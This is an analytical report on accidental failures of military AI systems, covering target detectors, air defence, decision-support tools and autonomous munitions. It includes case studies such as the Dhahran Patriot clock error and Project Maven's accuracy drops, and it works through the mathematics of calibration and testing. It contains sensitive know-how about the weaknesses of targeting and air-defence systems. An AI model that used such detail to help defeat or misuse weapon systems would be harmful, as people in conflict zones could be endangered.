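# Accidental failures of AI systems in military operations: how operators recognise and recover from them

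## What counts as an accidental failure, and who has to deal with it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone footage, classify aircraft on radar, rank targets, summarise intercepted messages and steer missiles. These systems can fail without enemy interference. Software trained on summer pictures can miss a tank in snow, and a database can still list a building as a barracks long after the soldiers have left. An accidental failure is a harmful or useless output or action of a system that no adversary has manipulated. The operator has to notice the failure and limit the damage. An operator is anyone who uses the system's output or supervises its actions during an operation, including a commander who approves a strike based on that output.

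In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) distinguished accidental failures from deliberate misuse and called them an urgent concern. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concluded from a study by Arthur Holland Michel that war degrades the data autonomous systems depend on, so some failures are certain and nobody can predict what they will be. If so, a list of known faults is useful to an operator but will never be complete.

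### Four kinds of system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues complain in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that debates about military AI lump together systems with quite different weaknesses. The differences that matter most to an operator are in what the screen shows and what a person can still change.

A detector takes in images, for example from a drone or a satellite, and outputs labels with scores, such as "truck, 0.91", each tied to a place in the frame. Operators usually see these as boxes over the picture. They can dismiss a box, study the raw footage, move the camera or ask for a second sensor. They can do much less about anything the software left unmarked, because nothing on the screen points to it.

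An air-defence system combines radar returns and replies from identification transponders into tracks, each showing one object's position, speed and heading over time. It then classifies each track, for example as a friendly aircraft or an incoming missile. The operator sees symbols on a display and, depending on the mode, either approves each launch or watches the system fire by itself, ready to stop it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon that fires by itself under such supervision an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and requires that a person be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The department waives that review for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed platforms against time-critical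 or saturation attacks, provided they engage only materiel targets. These systems still undergo ordinary testing, but the crews with the least time to intervene may be using weapons that did not go through the senior review.

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends or ranks actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical use. The software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the aircraft already overhead. Some of these systems include language models. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart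 System. Nothing happens without the operator's approval, but the list has already narrowed the choice, and time pressure makes checking hard. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

Autonomous vehicles and munitions use camera, radar and position data, along with limits that people set beforehand, such as an area or a type of target, to control their movement and, for munitions, to attack. The operator may have a video feed and a status display while the radio link holds. Some drones switch to autonomy when the link fails, so nobody can watch the software once it takes over. Wood and colleagues cite a Ukrainian module, made by TAF Drones, that continues towards the target after communication is lost. With a "fire and forget" missile, nearly all the human judgement comes before launch, when the crew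 tries to ensure that only the intended target will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

The kinds overlap, because a munition may carry a detector and a target list may depend on a thousand detections. The official categories are also unsettled. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update.

### How a learned model arrives at an answer

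Older military software follows rules that people wrote. Most current AI instead learns from examples: engineers choose a flexible mathematical function and adjust its parameters until its answers come close to the correct ones. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, illustrate this with a model that must recover the curve *y* = *x*² from only eleven slightly inaccurate points. Where the points lie close together, the fitted curve follows the true one well. Across a wide gap between two points, it can be far off because there was no training data there. The model still returns a value for every *x* in the gap, and nothing distinguishes those values from the accurate ones.

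The same thing happens with images, except that the curve runs through thousands of dimensions and nobody can see the gaps. A large amount of data does not close them by itself. The maker of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film, and doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive film frames do, but a crew cannot tell from the frame count alone whether any of the frames showed fog.

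Language models work on the same principle, taking text as input and producing likely next words. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a model that received a riddle in which the surgeon "is the boy's father" and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. A similar riddle with that answer is common on the web, and the model followed the familiar pattern rather than the words of the question. They also give a hypothetical military example, in which a system ranks a site highly because it resembles hostile sites from earlier wars, while people on the ground know that the site is now used for civilian logistics.

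When a classifier outputs "tank, 0.94", the score comes from the same fitted function as the label. Training pushes scores to agree with the labels in the training data, so at best 0.94 reflects how often similar training images showed tanks. It equals the chance that there is a tank only if the fit is good and the images in use come from the same mix as the training images. Engineers call a model calibrated when, for example, nine in ten of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct. They can measure this only on data they have, and a good result on summer imagery is little evidence that the model will be calibrated in winter. Many classifiers also divide a total of 1 among a fixed list of labels. If the list holds only tanks, trucks and buses, the classifier has to label a combine harvester as one of the three, possibly with a high score. Better methods for estimating uncertainty exist, but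 as Stadelmann and colleagues note, they take computing power and expertise, and commercial systems often lack them.

Small error rates also add up. In another of their examples, a model that inspects objects is right on 95% of image patches, and a large object takes 30 patches. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one per object is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. In practice the same glare can spoil several neighbouring patches, which would leave fewer objects affected but with more mistakes on each.

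### Ways of being wrong

A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, and a miss is a failure to report something that is. Detectors usually display only what scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into detections but lets in more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both unless the scores perfectly separate targets from everything else.

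The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system was designed and tested to work. Makers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain, which covers things like weather, place and time of day. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the European aviation regulator extends the idea to any AI-based system, though every such description is an approximation. For military command, the envelope also has to include the system's role. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) ties confidence in a system to a specific role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. Good results as an adviser are therefore weak evidence of how the same software will perform as a planner. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points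 out that a model can reach the Pentagon's readiness level for a prototype in its operational environment, even with a successful field trial, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, a difference engineers call distribution shift.

A silent failure produces a normal-looking output and no warning. Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical chemical plant in which a windstorm damages the sensors, the control software keeps showing "safe", and the staff leave the vents open while chlorine escapes. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a slower failure, in which software that flags sudden departures from routine misses a gradual change in enemy movements that would worry an experienced analyst. The Department of Defense requires weapon interfaces to give transparent feedback on system status, which helps with a failed sensor or a lost link but much less when every component is working and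 the classification is wrong.

### Accident or attack?

In this report, an accidental failure is one that no adversary caused. It can still involve human error, as when an operator types the wrong coordinates and the system acts on them as entered. The US Department of Defense defines "failure" more broadly, covering jamming, decoys and cyberattacks as well as coding errors, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists adversaries as a source of failure, alongside data, models, tools and people.

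If a detector loses a column of trucks in dust thrown up by a landing helicopter, the miss is accidental. The same is true if the trucks are hidden by smoke from a fuel depot that happened to catch fire in the fighting. But if the enemy lays a smoke screen to hide the trucks, the miss isn't accidental, even though nobody touched the software, because the enemy acted in order to blind the sensor.

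A similar distinction applies to records. A failure caused by an outdated database entry is accidental, but one caused by an entry that an enemy agent planted is not. It is harder to classify a case where an enemy notices an outdated entry and leaves it alone, hoping it will lead to a strike on civilians who have since moved into the site. The database error is still accidental because nobody falsified the entry, but the enemy's use of it is deliberate.

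A radio link may be lost because of a broken connector or jamming. The U.S. Army's electronic warfare manual, *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), adds a third possibility, that both sides are using the same frequency. This is also an accident, because although the enemy's transmitter causes the loss, nobody is attacking the link.

Operators often can't tell at first whether they are facing a malfunction, unintentional interference or jamming. Subtle jamming makes no sound, so when friendly signals stop arriving on a radio that seems normal, the user suspects a malfunction. Conversely, soldiers who know that their own unit carries jammers against roadside bombs may blame them for problems caused by a faulty radio or operator error, and then lose confidence in equipment that works. The manual offers quick tests. If the interference continues with the antenna disconnected, the radio itself is probably at fault.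 If moving the antenna a short distance noticeably changes the strength of the interference, the source is probably nearby and unintentional; little change may mean jamming.

Operators don't need to know the cause of interference before they deal with it, however. The U.S. Army tells users to reduce the effect whatever the source, and to report it even if they overcome it. An older manual chapter, the U.S. Army's *Remedial Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, puts overcoming a jamming incident ahead of formally identifying the signal. Applied to AI, this means an operator who doubts an output should first stop relying on it and get the information another way, then keep the evidence and report the problem, and leave the cause for later. That first response has to be safe whether the cause is jamming or a malfunction. A jammer typically pauses to listen for the effect, so a unit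 that shuts down or discusses the problem on the air gives the enemy useful information. With a plain malfunction, the same behaviour might do no harm.

### From fault to harm

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses standard engineering definitions, in which an error is a wrong state or a human mistake, a fault is its manifestation in the software, and a failure is the system's inability to perform within specified limits. This definition of failure fits learned systems badly. A detector with a specified accuracy of 95% that mislabels one bus in twenty is still within its limits, even though it has failed from the viewpoint of an operator about to approve a strike on the mislabelled bus. It is therefore more useful to follow the chain of effects, in which a fault leads to a wrong output, the output to a wrong action, and the action to harm.

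Arnold and Toner's fictional missile-defence system, Global Eye, shows how short this chain can be. Its vision software cannot distinguish an unusual glare from missile launches (the fault), so the system reports launches (the wrong output) and automatically fires interceptors (the wrong action). Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar and order a retaliatory strike. The last good chance to prevent this came earlier, when someone decided to let the system fire without approval. The chemical plant did have people between output and action, but they had come to trust the readout, an example of automation bias.

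| System | Before the output | Between output and action | Between action and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Keep it out of untested conditions | Check the raw image or a second sensor | Stop whoever is acting on the detection |
| Air defence | Choose between manual and automatic fire | Withhold approval, or override within seconds | Abort the interceptor, if the design allows |
| Decision support | Check the age and origin of the data | Trace the recommendation to its sources; reject it | Cancel the order |
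| Autonomous vehicle or munition | Limit area, time and target type | Intervene while the link holds | Abort or divert, if the link and design allow |

The best public investigations of how such chains unfold concern older, rule-based automation, especially the US Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Many of their lessons about people still apply. Having only seconds to decide, seeing a classification without the reasons for it, and having poor contact with neighbouring units are just as dangerous for a crew when the classification comes from a neural network.

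The lessons about the fault itself carry over less well. Investigators of a rule-based system can look for the rule that misfired and engineers can rewrite it, but a learned model has no such rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that techniques for making AI more robust may solve one problem while worsening another. An operator's sense of which cases are hard is also a poor guide to where a model will fail, since it may misread an image that a person would find easy. Most deployed models have parameters that are fixed before use, so a model that mistook a bus for a missile launcher is liable to do it again, even after people have noticed the error.

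## Finding out how a system fails before relying on it

A crew that knows which mistakes its system repeats can prepare for them. Engineers do this by listing the system's failure modes, the particular ways it goes wrong, with the cause and signs of each. Most such lists are meant for other engineers. For example, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines AI failures in three air and missile defence scenarios and proposes remedies for developers. Operators can't retrain the model, so their list has to consist of things they can see and act on during a mission.

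### Five steps and six questions

A method by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, adapts well to this purpose. They wrote it for designers, who can still change the system, but most of it needs no access to the code. It has five steps:

1. Draw the work as a diagram, with one lane for the person and one for the machine.
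2. Mark every point where something passes between the lanes, such as a recommendation appearing on a screen.
3. Go through a general list of failures at each of these points.
4. Rewrite the failures that could happen there in the terms of the job.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. They apply the general failure "output is unstable" to the point where the controller receives the recommendation, and it becomes "the recommended order keeps changing". If controllers can't make sense of a recommendation in time, they may start to ignore the system, or accept its advice without understanding it. The researchers did not measure whether the method finds failures that experienced staff would overlook.

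Suppose a unit flies drones whose software draws boxes around vehicles in the video. An analyst confirms or dismisses each box and passes the confirmed ones to a planning cell. The step where the boxes reach the analyst needs the closest examination. Larwood and colleagues pose six questions about a machine's output, covering accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness.

Accuracy is the chance that a system gives an acceptable answer on inputs drawn from a given mix. For a detector that draws boxes around vehicles, two figures measure accuracy. Recall is the share of real vehicles that get a box, and precision is the share of boxes that contain a vehicle. The unit can estimate precision on its own missions by checking the boxes, but to estimate recall it needs footage in which the location of every vehicle is already known.

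Bias here means any persistent pattern in the wrong answers, whatever its source. A second pass of the drone will probably catch targets that the detector missed at random, but if the detector always misses trucks parked against buildings, the second pass will miss them too.

Variability means giving different answers to the same input. Language models do this by design. A detector normally gives the same boxes for the same frame, but software that carries information over from earlier frames may not, so testers can replay one clip from several starting points to check. Stability means that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. If a detector shows a box only when the score is at least 0.5, the box around a truck that scores 0.49 in one frame and 0.51 in the next will blink on and off. Engineers can reduce this with hysteresis, for example by showing the box when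 the score reaches 0.6 and removing it only when the score falls below 0.4.

The question about uncertainty covers how the system treats doubtful inputs and how it reports its own confidence. A detector may treat a blurred frame the same as a sharp one, or assign a confidence score of 0.9 to detections that are correct half the time. For robustness, the unit needs to know whether performance declines gradually or collapses near the edge of the operating envelope. It can test this by flying over its own parked trucks, slightly higher or later in the evening on each pass.

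Larwood and colleagues also ask whether people use the output as the designer intended. A detector built to draw attention to vehicles is poorly suited to confirming that a road is empty. If it misses a truck, an analyst who is watching for boxes doesn't look there, the planning cell hears that the road is clear, and a convoy sets out. A flickering box can also cause a worse error if a tracker opens a new track each time the box returns, because one truck then appears as five on the map.

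The unit's list might look like this. The rows are examples, and a real list would give numerical limits from tests of the actual detector.

| Condition | What goes wrong | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles partly under trees | Misses | No boxes, although dust or fresh tracks suggest traffic | Search the raw video; do not report the area clear |
| Dusk | Unstable scores | Boxes vanish and return on a vehicle that is still there | Count by eye; switch to the thermal camera if testers have covered it |
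| Above the tested altitude | Misses and wrong labels | Altitude reading over the limit | Descend, or use the boxes only as hints |
| Farm or building machinery | Wrong label with a high score | A "tank" that drives up and down a field | Confirm the type from another angle or sensor |
| New software version | Any row above may be wrong | Version number differs from the one on the list | Re-run saved clips before relying on the list |

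The third column is the hardest to fill. For silent failures, the operator has to watch for the condition that causes them, such as an altitude above the tested limit.

### What a test result can tell an operator

A crew needs to know where a detector is likely to fail, and an average over all conditions can hide this. Suppose testers show the detector 1,000 vehicles, and it finds 873 of the 900 in the open and 55 of the 100 under trees. It finds 92.8% overall, but a crew searching a forest should expect it to find only 55%. Public figures for real systems are rarely split in this way. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the latest public figures for the Pentagon's Maven system date from 2024, when it identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84%. Those figures are useful to someone deciding whether to buy the software,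 but they don't help an analyst judge which of its detections to doubt.

Tests without a single failure are easy to over-read. If the detector fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

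(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate *p* at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. If it were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 200 uses is 87%.

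The bound holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. If they spread the 300 trials evenly over six conditions, each condition gets 50 trials and a bound of about 6%. The trials must also be independent, and 300 frames of one truck on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 300. Testers also need to count misses and false alarms separately, because a test on footage full of vehicles gives little evidence of how often the detector reports vehicles on an empty road.

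### Dhahran, 1991: a warning without a number

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, did not engage it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it started. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's 24-bit registers stored a truncated value. GAO put the resulting error at 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours. The clock ticked 3.6 million times in those 100 hours, so each tick added only about 0.000000095 seconds to the error.

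The radar then looked for the missile inside a small window around the predicted position, called the range gate. As the clock error grew, the window drifted away from the target:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the tracking window was off by half its size, and the system could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

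Two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army had enough data to work out how long a Patriot battery could run before it lost targets. US commanders had decided against fitting data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the tracking window after 8 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50%, enough to lose a target, after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The office did not make this calculation. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, without defining "very long". Officials told GAO they had assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February,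 the day after the attack.

A crew reading the message could not tell whether "very long" meant 12 hours or 100. The remedy was to switch the system off and on, which reset the clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds. A usable warning might have read: "Restart every four hours. After 20 hours the battery cannot track a Scud. A restart takes up to 90 seconds, so agree the time with a neighbouring battery." The crew could have followed this with only a watch. Including the reason matters because a commander may be reluctant to take a battery offline in wartime.

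No formula predicts how many targets a learned detector will miss as the light fades, so testers have to find the limit by experiment. The warning should still state the conditions, the miss rate and what to do, for example "In the last half hour before sunset it missed four trucks in ten; search the raw video." A warning that "performance may degrade in low light" is too vague for an analyst to use, and repeats the mistake of 21 February.

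### Why crews inherit known faults

The Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site, but in Saudi Arabia the Army kept it in one place and left it on. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding treats this gap between what designers expect and what users do as typical of how armed forces buy software. Under the "waterfall" model, a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the product, and soldiers try it only near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because developers never learn how crews will use the system, and because changing the design is too expensive by the time crews object to a confusing screen or a known flaw.

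Ding tests the idea against two older explanations. Normal accident theory holds that in systems with many interacting parts and little slack, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster. The theory of high-reliability organisations holds that experienced people and a good safety culture can prevent this. He therefore looks for faults that developers could have foreseen and that better training could not have fixed.

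His best example is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after its crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The ship's Aegis system had the correct altitude, but its display did not show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. On the USS *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017 with the loss of ten sailors, operators regularly disabled the steering touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. Before Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but operator training did not cover this.

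Ding's fourth case is a success. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, repaired an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours with help from the tool's users.

These cases make it hard to blame crews alone. They are weaker evidence that the waterfall model raises the accident rate, since it was the usual way of developing military software and must also have produced many systems that never caused an accident. All four cases are American, and Ding grants that Kessel Run's record here is based on one mission. Dhahran also fits his argument less well than he suggests. He writes that the Army gave the fix no priority, but GAO found that the Project Office released it five days after the Israeli data arrived. Army officials blamed wartime transport for the remaining delay. Ding adds that better organisation in the Army could not have prevented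 the failure, but the Army office that wrote the message might well have prevented it by including "20 hours".

### When the model changes

Ding proposes releasing software in short cycles and letting users comment on each version. But each new version of a model makes the operator's list of failures out of date. Retraining can adjust all the parameters together, so an update that improves detection in snow may change the answers on sand. Suppose version 1 misses 30 of 600 vehicles in a set of saved clips and version 2 misses only 24. If version 1 found 15 of those 24, most of the misses are now in places where the crew has learned to trust the detector. Operators can see this by comparing the versions clip by clip, but not by comparing their averages. Each new version also resets to zero the count of clean trials used in the 3/*n* bound.

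In 2026 the Pentagon set out to make such changes much more frequent. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, aimed to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Secretary Pete Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also asked for operators' feedback within days, which is close to what Ding recommends.

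In June, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to provide frontier models "without delay" and to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. He also dropped his predecessor's layers of review before deployment, as Small Wars Journal (2026) noted. The January strategy set the aim of deployment within 30 days. The published memorandum contains no such rule, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates deployment within a month.

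Weapons come under stricter rules than decision-support systems. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational tests, though the White House has since ordered an update. The directive does not cover decision-support systems, which may contain language models that vendors replace every few months. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September, covers nearly all of the department's software and requires operational testers to plan early, observe development and build their evaluations into the delivery process.

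There are probably too few people to do this. Kane and Chaudhry report that Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Deployment can also be slower than the 30-day aim implies. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. But security testing checks whether software endangers the network, and Kane and Chaudhry stress that measuring how well the software does its job is a separate task.

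There is a case for updating quickly, since an update that arrived a day earlier might have saved the soldiers at Dhahran. But that update corrected a fault that its developers understood, whereas a new language model replaces the old one's errors with different ones, and at first nobody knows what they are. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to repeat their tests with each new version and compare the results with those of human analysts. A unit that can't wait for this can at least put the version number at the top of its list, keep the clips and questions that earlier versions got wrong, along with some they handled well, and rerun them all after each update.

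### The failures nobody listed

A sceptic could still object that the worst failures are the ones missing from the list, and one of the 2003 Patriot accidents supports this. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, which contributed to a Patriot shooting down a US Navy F/A-18. Ding concedes that developers would have had difficulty discovering the problem beforehand.

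Someone had noticed the clock error, the missing altitude indicator and the touch screen problem before people died. This is less impressive than it looks in hindsight, because investigators can find an earlier complaint after almost any accident, and nobody counts the complaints that no accident followed. The evidence from Dhahran is less open to this doubt, because the Project Office had the data, the fix and a warning on file before the attack.

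A list of failure conditions does harm if a crew assumes that any condition not on it is safe. The list therefore needs a row for every condition that nobody has tested, telling the crew to treat the output there as unconfirmed. Random trials also help, because testers count failures that nobody predicted. The 3/*n* bound therefore covers unlisted failures too, provided that they occur within the tested conditions and testers recognise them. Beyond those conditions, some systems have monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs. The operator can also base some rows on symptoms instead of causes. For example, "If no boxes appear for ten minutes over a busy road, look at the raw video" works for a dirty lens, a frozen feed or a fault that nobody has thought of.

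## Failures in target recognition and autonomous vehicles

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. The model did well when it looked for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor angled to the side. Engineers then had it look for several missiles in data from a sensor pointed almost straight down. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model was right about 25% of the time on this second task but reported 90% confidence.

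The 90% was the model's confidence in its own answers, not its score on an earlier test. A crew that trusted it would have expected ten errors in a hundred answers and got about 75. Hiding low-confidence answers would not have helped much, because the wrong answers also had high confidence scores. Simpson blamed the training data. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one officer's remarks and includes no count of trials. The test also changed the angle and the number of missiles together, so it can't show which mattered more.

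### New terrain, weather and angles

The Air Force model encountered a distribution shift, which a change in viewing angle alone can cause. A missile launcher's wheels, cab and tube are visible from the side, but from above it looks like a long rectangle, as many trucks do. Snow also changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, and crews modify their vehicles, for example by welding on cages to protect against drones.

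*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* also cites Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, who traces such failures to training sets with too many pictures taken from one angle. Armed forces can't photograph Chinese missiles from every side, as carmakers can with pedestrians. Developers therefore add artificial images, but these introduce another shift between the training data and the real images the model later processes.

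The fullest public record of distribution shift in the field comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that early software labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Models' success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Maven team eventually cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there.

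Other figures for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings one week into combat trials in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites Manson's figure for the first models in unfamiliar terrain, which is below 30% and sometimes below 10%. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the later comparison with human analysts, 60% for Maven and 84% for the analysts, but warns that the training data were mostly from deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere.

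Plotting these numbers as a trend would be a mistake, because "accuracy" can mean recall or precision and the accounts rarely specify which. The models have also changed many times since. The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is more informative than any single figure, because it suggests that a success rate measured in one place does not hold when the same software is used in another.

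Analysts may still do better with Maven than without it, even though it scored 60% against their 84%. In one test on recorded video, Maven picked out a shepherd in under a second, whereas the analyst who originally watched the feed had needed 40 seconds. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) describes a raid in which an early model found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. At the time, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. If the 60% and 84% are shares of targets found, and the errors are independent, a person and the software together would miss 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of the targets. The real figure is probably higher, since trees and snow hide targets from both, and the pair would also have to sort through each other's false alarms. Long after its arrival in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre,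 or 200 in an area of four kilometres by five. The chance that any one alert is correct then depends on how many real targets Maven also detects in that area.

Distribution shift triggers no alert, but operators can often detect it from the model's output. The number of boxes per minute may jump or collapse when a drone crosses from farmland to forest, even though traffic on the ground looks the same. Absurd labels are another sign. If the model labels something in the sky as a school bus, the analyst should dismiss that box and also trust the believable labels from that feed less, because the same model produced them under the same conditions.

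A unit that moves to new terrain can quickly check its detector on ten of its own vehicles, parked well apart in typical surroundings. If the detector still found 70% of vehicles, it would find three or fewer of the ten in only about one check in a hundred. Ten vehicles are too few to measure the new detection rate, but enough to notice a fall as large as the one in the Philippines. Until that rate is measured, the new terrain belongs on the unit's list as an untested condition.

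### When the background gives the answer

A model can also learn the wrong thing from good images. Suppose nearly all the training images of missile launchers show them on concrete pads, and nearly all the images of ordinary trucks show them on roads. The model can then label most of the training images correctly by detecting concrete, and training reinforces this shortcut. A test set collected at the same sites will not expose the error, but the model can misclassify a fuel truck parked on concrete or a launcher in a wood.

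The Philippine result may be partly a case of this, if the models had learned to find people by their contrast with pale ground. The published figures can't distinguish this effect from that of the jungle simply being new to the models.

An operator can check whether the model is responding to the background instead of the vehicle. If the box stays on the pad after the vehicle has left, or the score collapses as soon as the vehicle reaches the road, the model is probably relying heavily on the background. The operator can test this easily by moving the camera so that the same vehicle appears against something else. Engineers can test it more carefully by covering parts of a saved image and running the model again. If the score barely changes with the vehicle covered, the model wasn't basing the score on the vehicle. A second camera feeding the same model is a poor check because it may show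 the same background.

### Forced choice

When a classifier has to pick from a fixed list of classes, the arithmetic can make a bad pick look certain. The model first computes a raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the classes are tank, truck and bus, and an image gets scores of 4, 1 and 0:

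| Class | Raw score | *e* to that power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 54.60 | 93.6% |
| Truck | 1 | 2.72 | 4.7% |
| Bus | 0 | 1.00 | 1.7% |

The screen shows "tank, 94%", which means that the score for "tank" was well above the scores for "truck" and "bus". No step in the calculation tests whether the image shows any of the three, so a combine harvester with the same scores gets the same label and percentage. The raw scores don't even have to be high. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so −6, −9 and −10 give the same percentages as 4, 1 and 0.

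Developers can add a class for "none of these". If that class also scored 4 in this example, the tank's share would drop to 48%. But they have to train the class on examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a tank. Another design gives each class its own yes-or-no score, using the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) for a raw score *s*. An object that resembles nothing on the list gets a low raw score for every class. A raw score of −6 becomes 0.2%, and the operator sees no box. But a harvester that scores 4 as a tank still comes out at 98%, so this design doesn't filter out objects that resemble the wrong class.

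Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes that displays add a margin to the confidence score, such as "92% confident" with a calibration error of plus or minus 15%. That would be better than the score alone, but a margin of that size would not have covered the Air Force model's error of 65 percentage points on the unfamiliar data. The article also suggests showing how long ago anyone checked the training data against current conditions, which would probably be more useful to a crew in a new place.

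Operators can't see the raw scores, but they can keep the list of classes next to the screen. If the list includes no agricultural machinery, they have reason to doubt every "tank" label in farming country at harvest time. A label that flips from "tank" to "bus" as the drone circles, with high confidence each time, is another sign that the object may well be neither. The analyst should report it as an unidentified vehicle until someone has looked at the picture without the label.

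### When a track changes vehicle

A tracker can transfer a correct label to the wrong object. It follows a vehicle by predicting where it will be in the next frame and linking the track to a detection near that point. This works well while the vehicle stays in view. When the vehicle goes under a bridge or behind a building, there is no detection to link, so the tracker keeps predicting and accepts detections from a wider and wider stretch of road.

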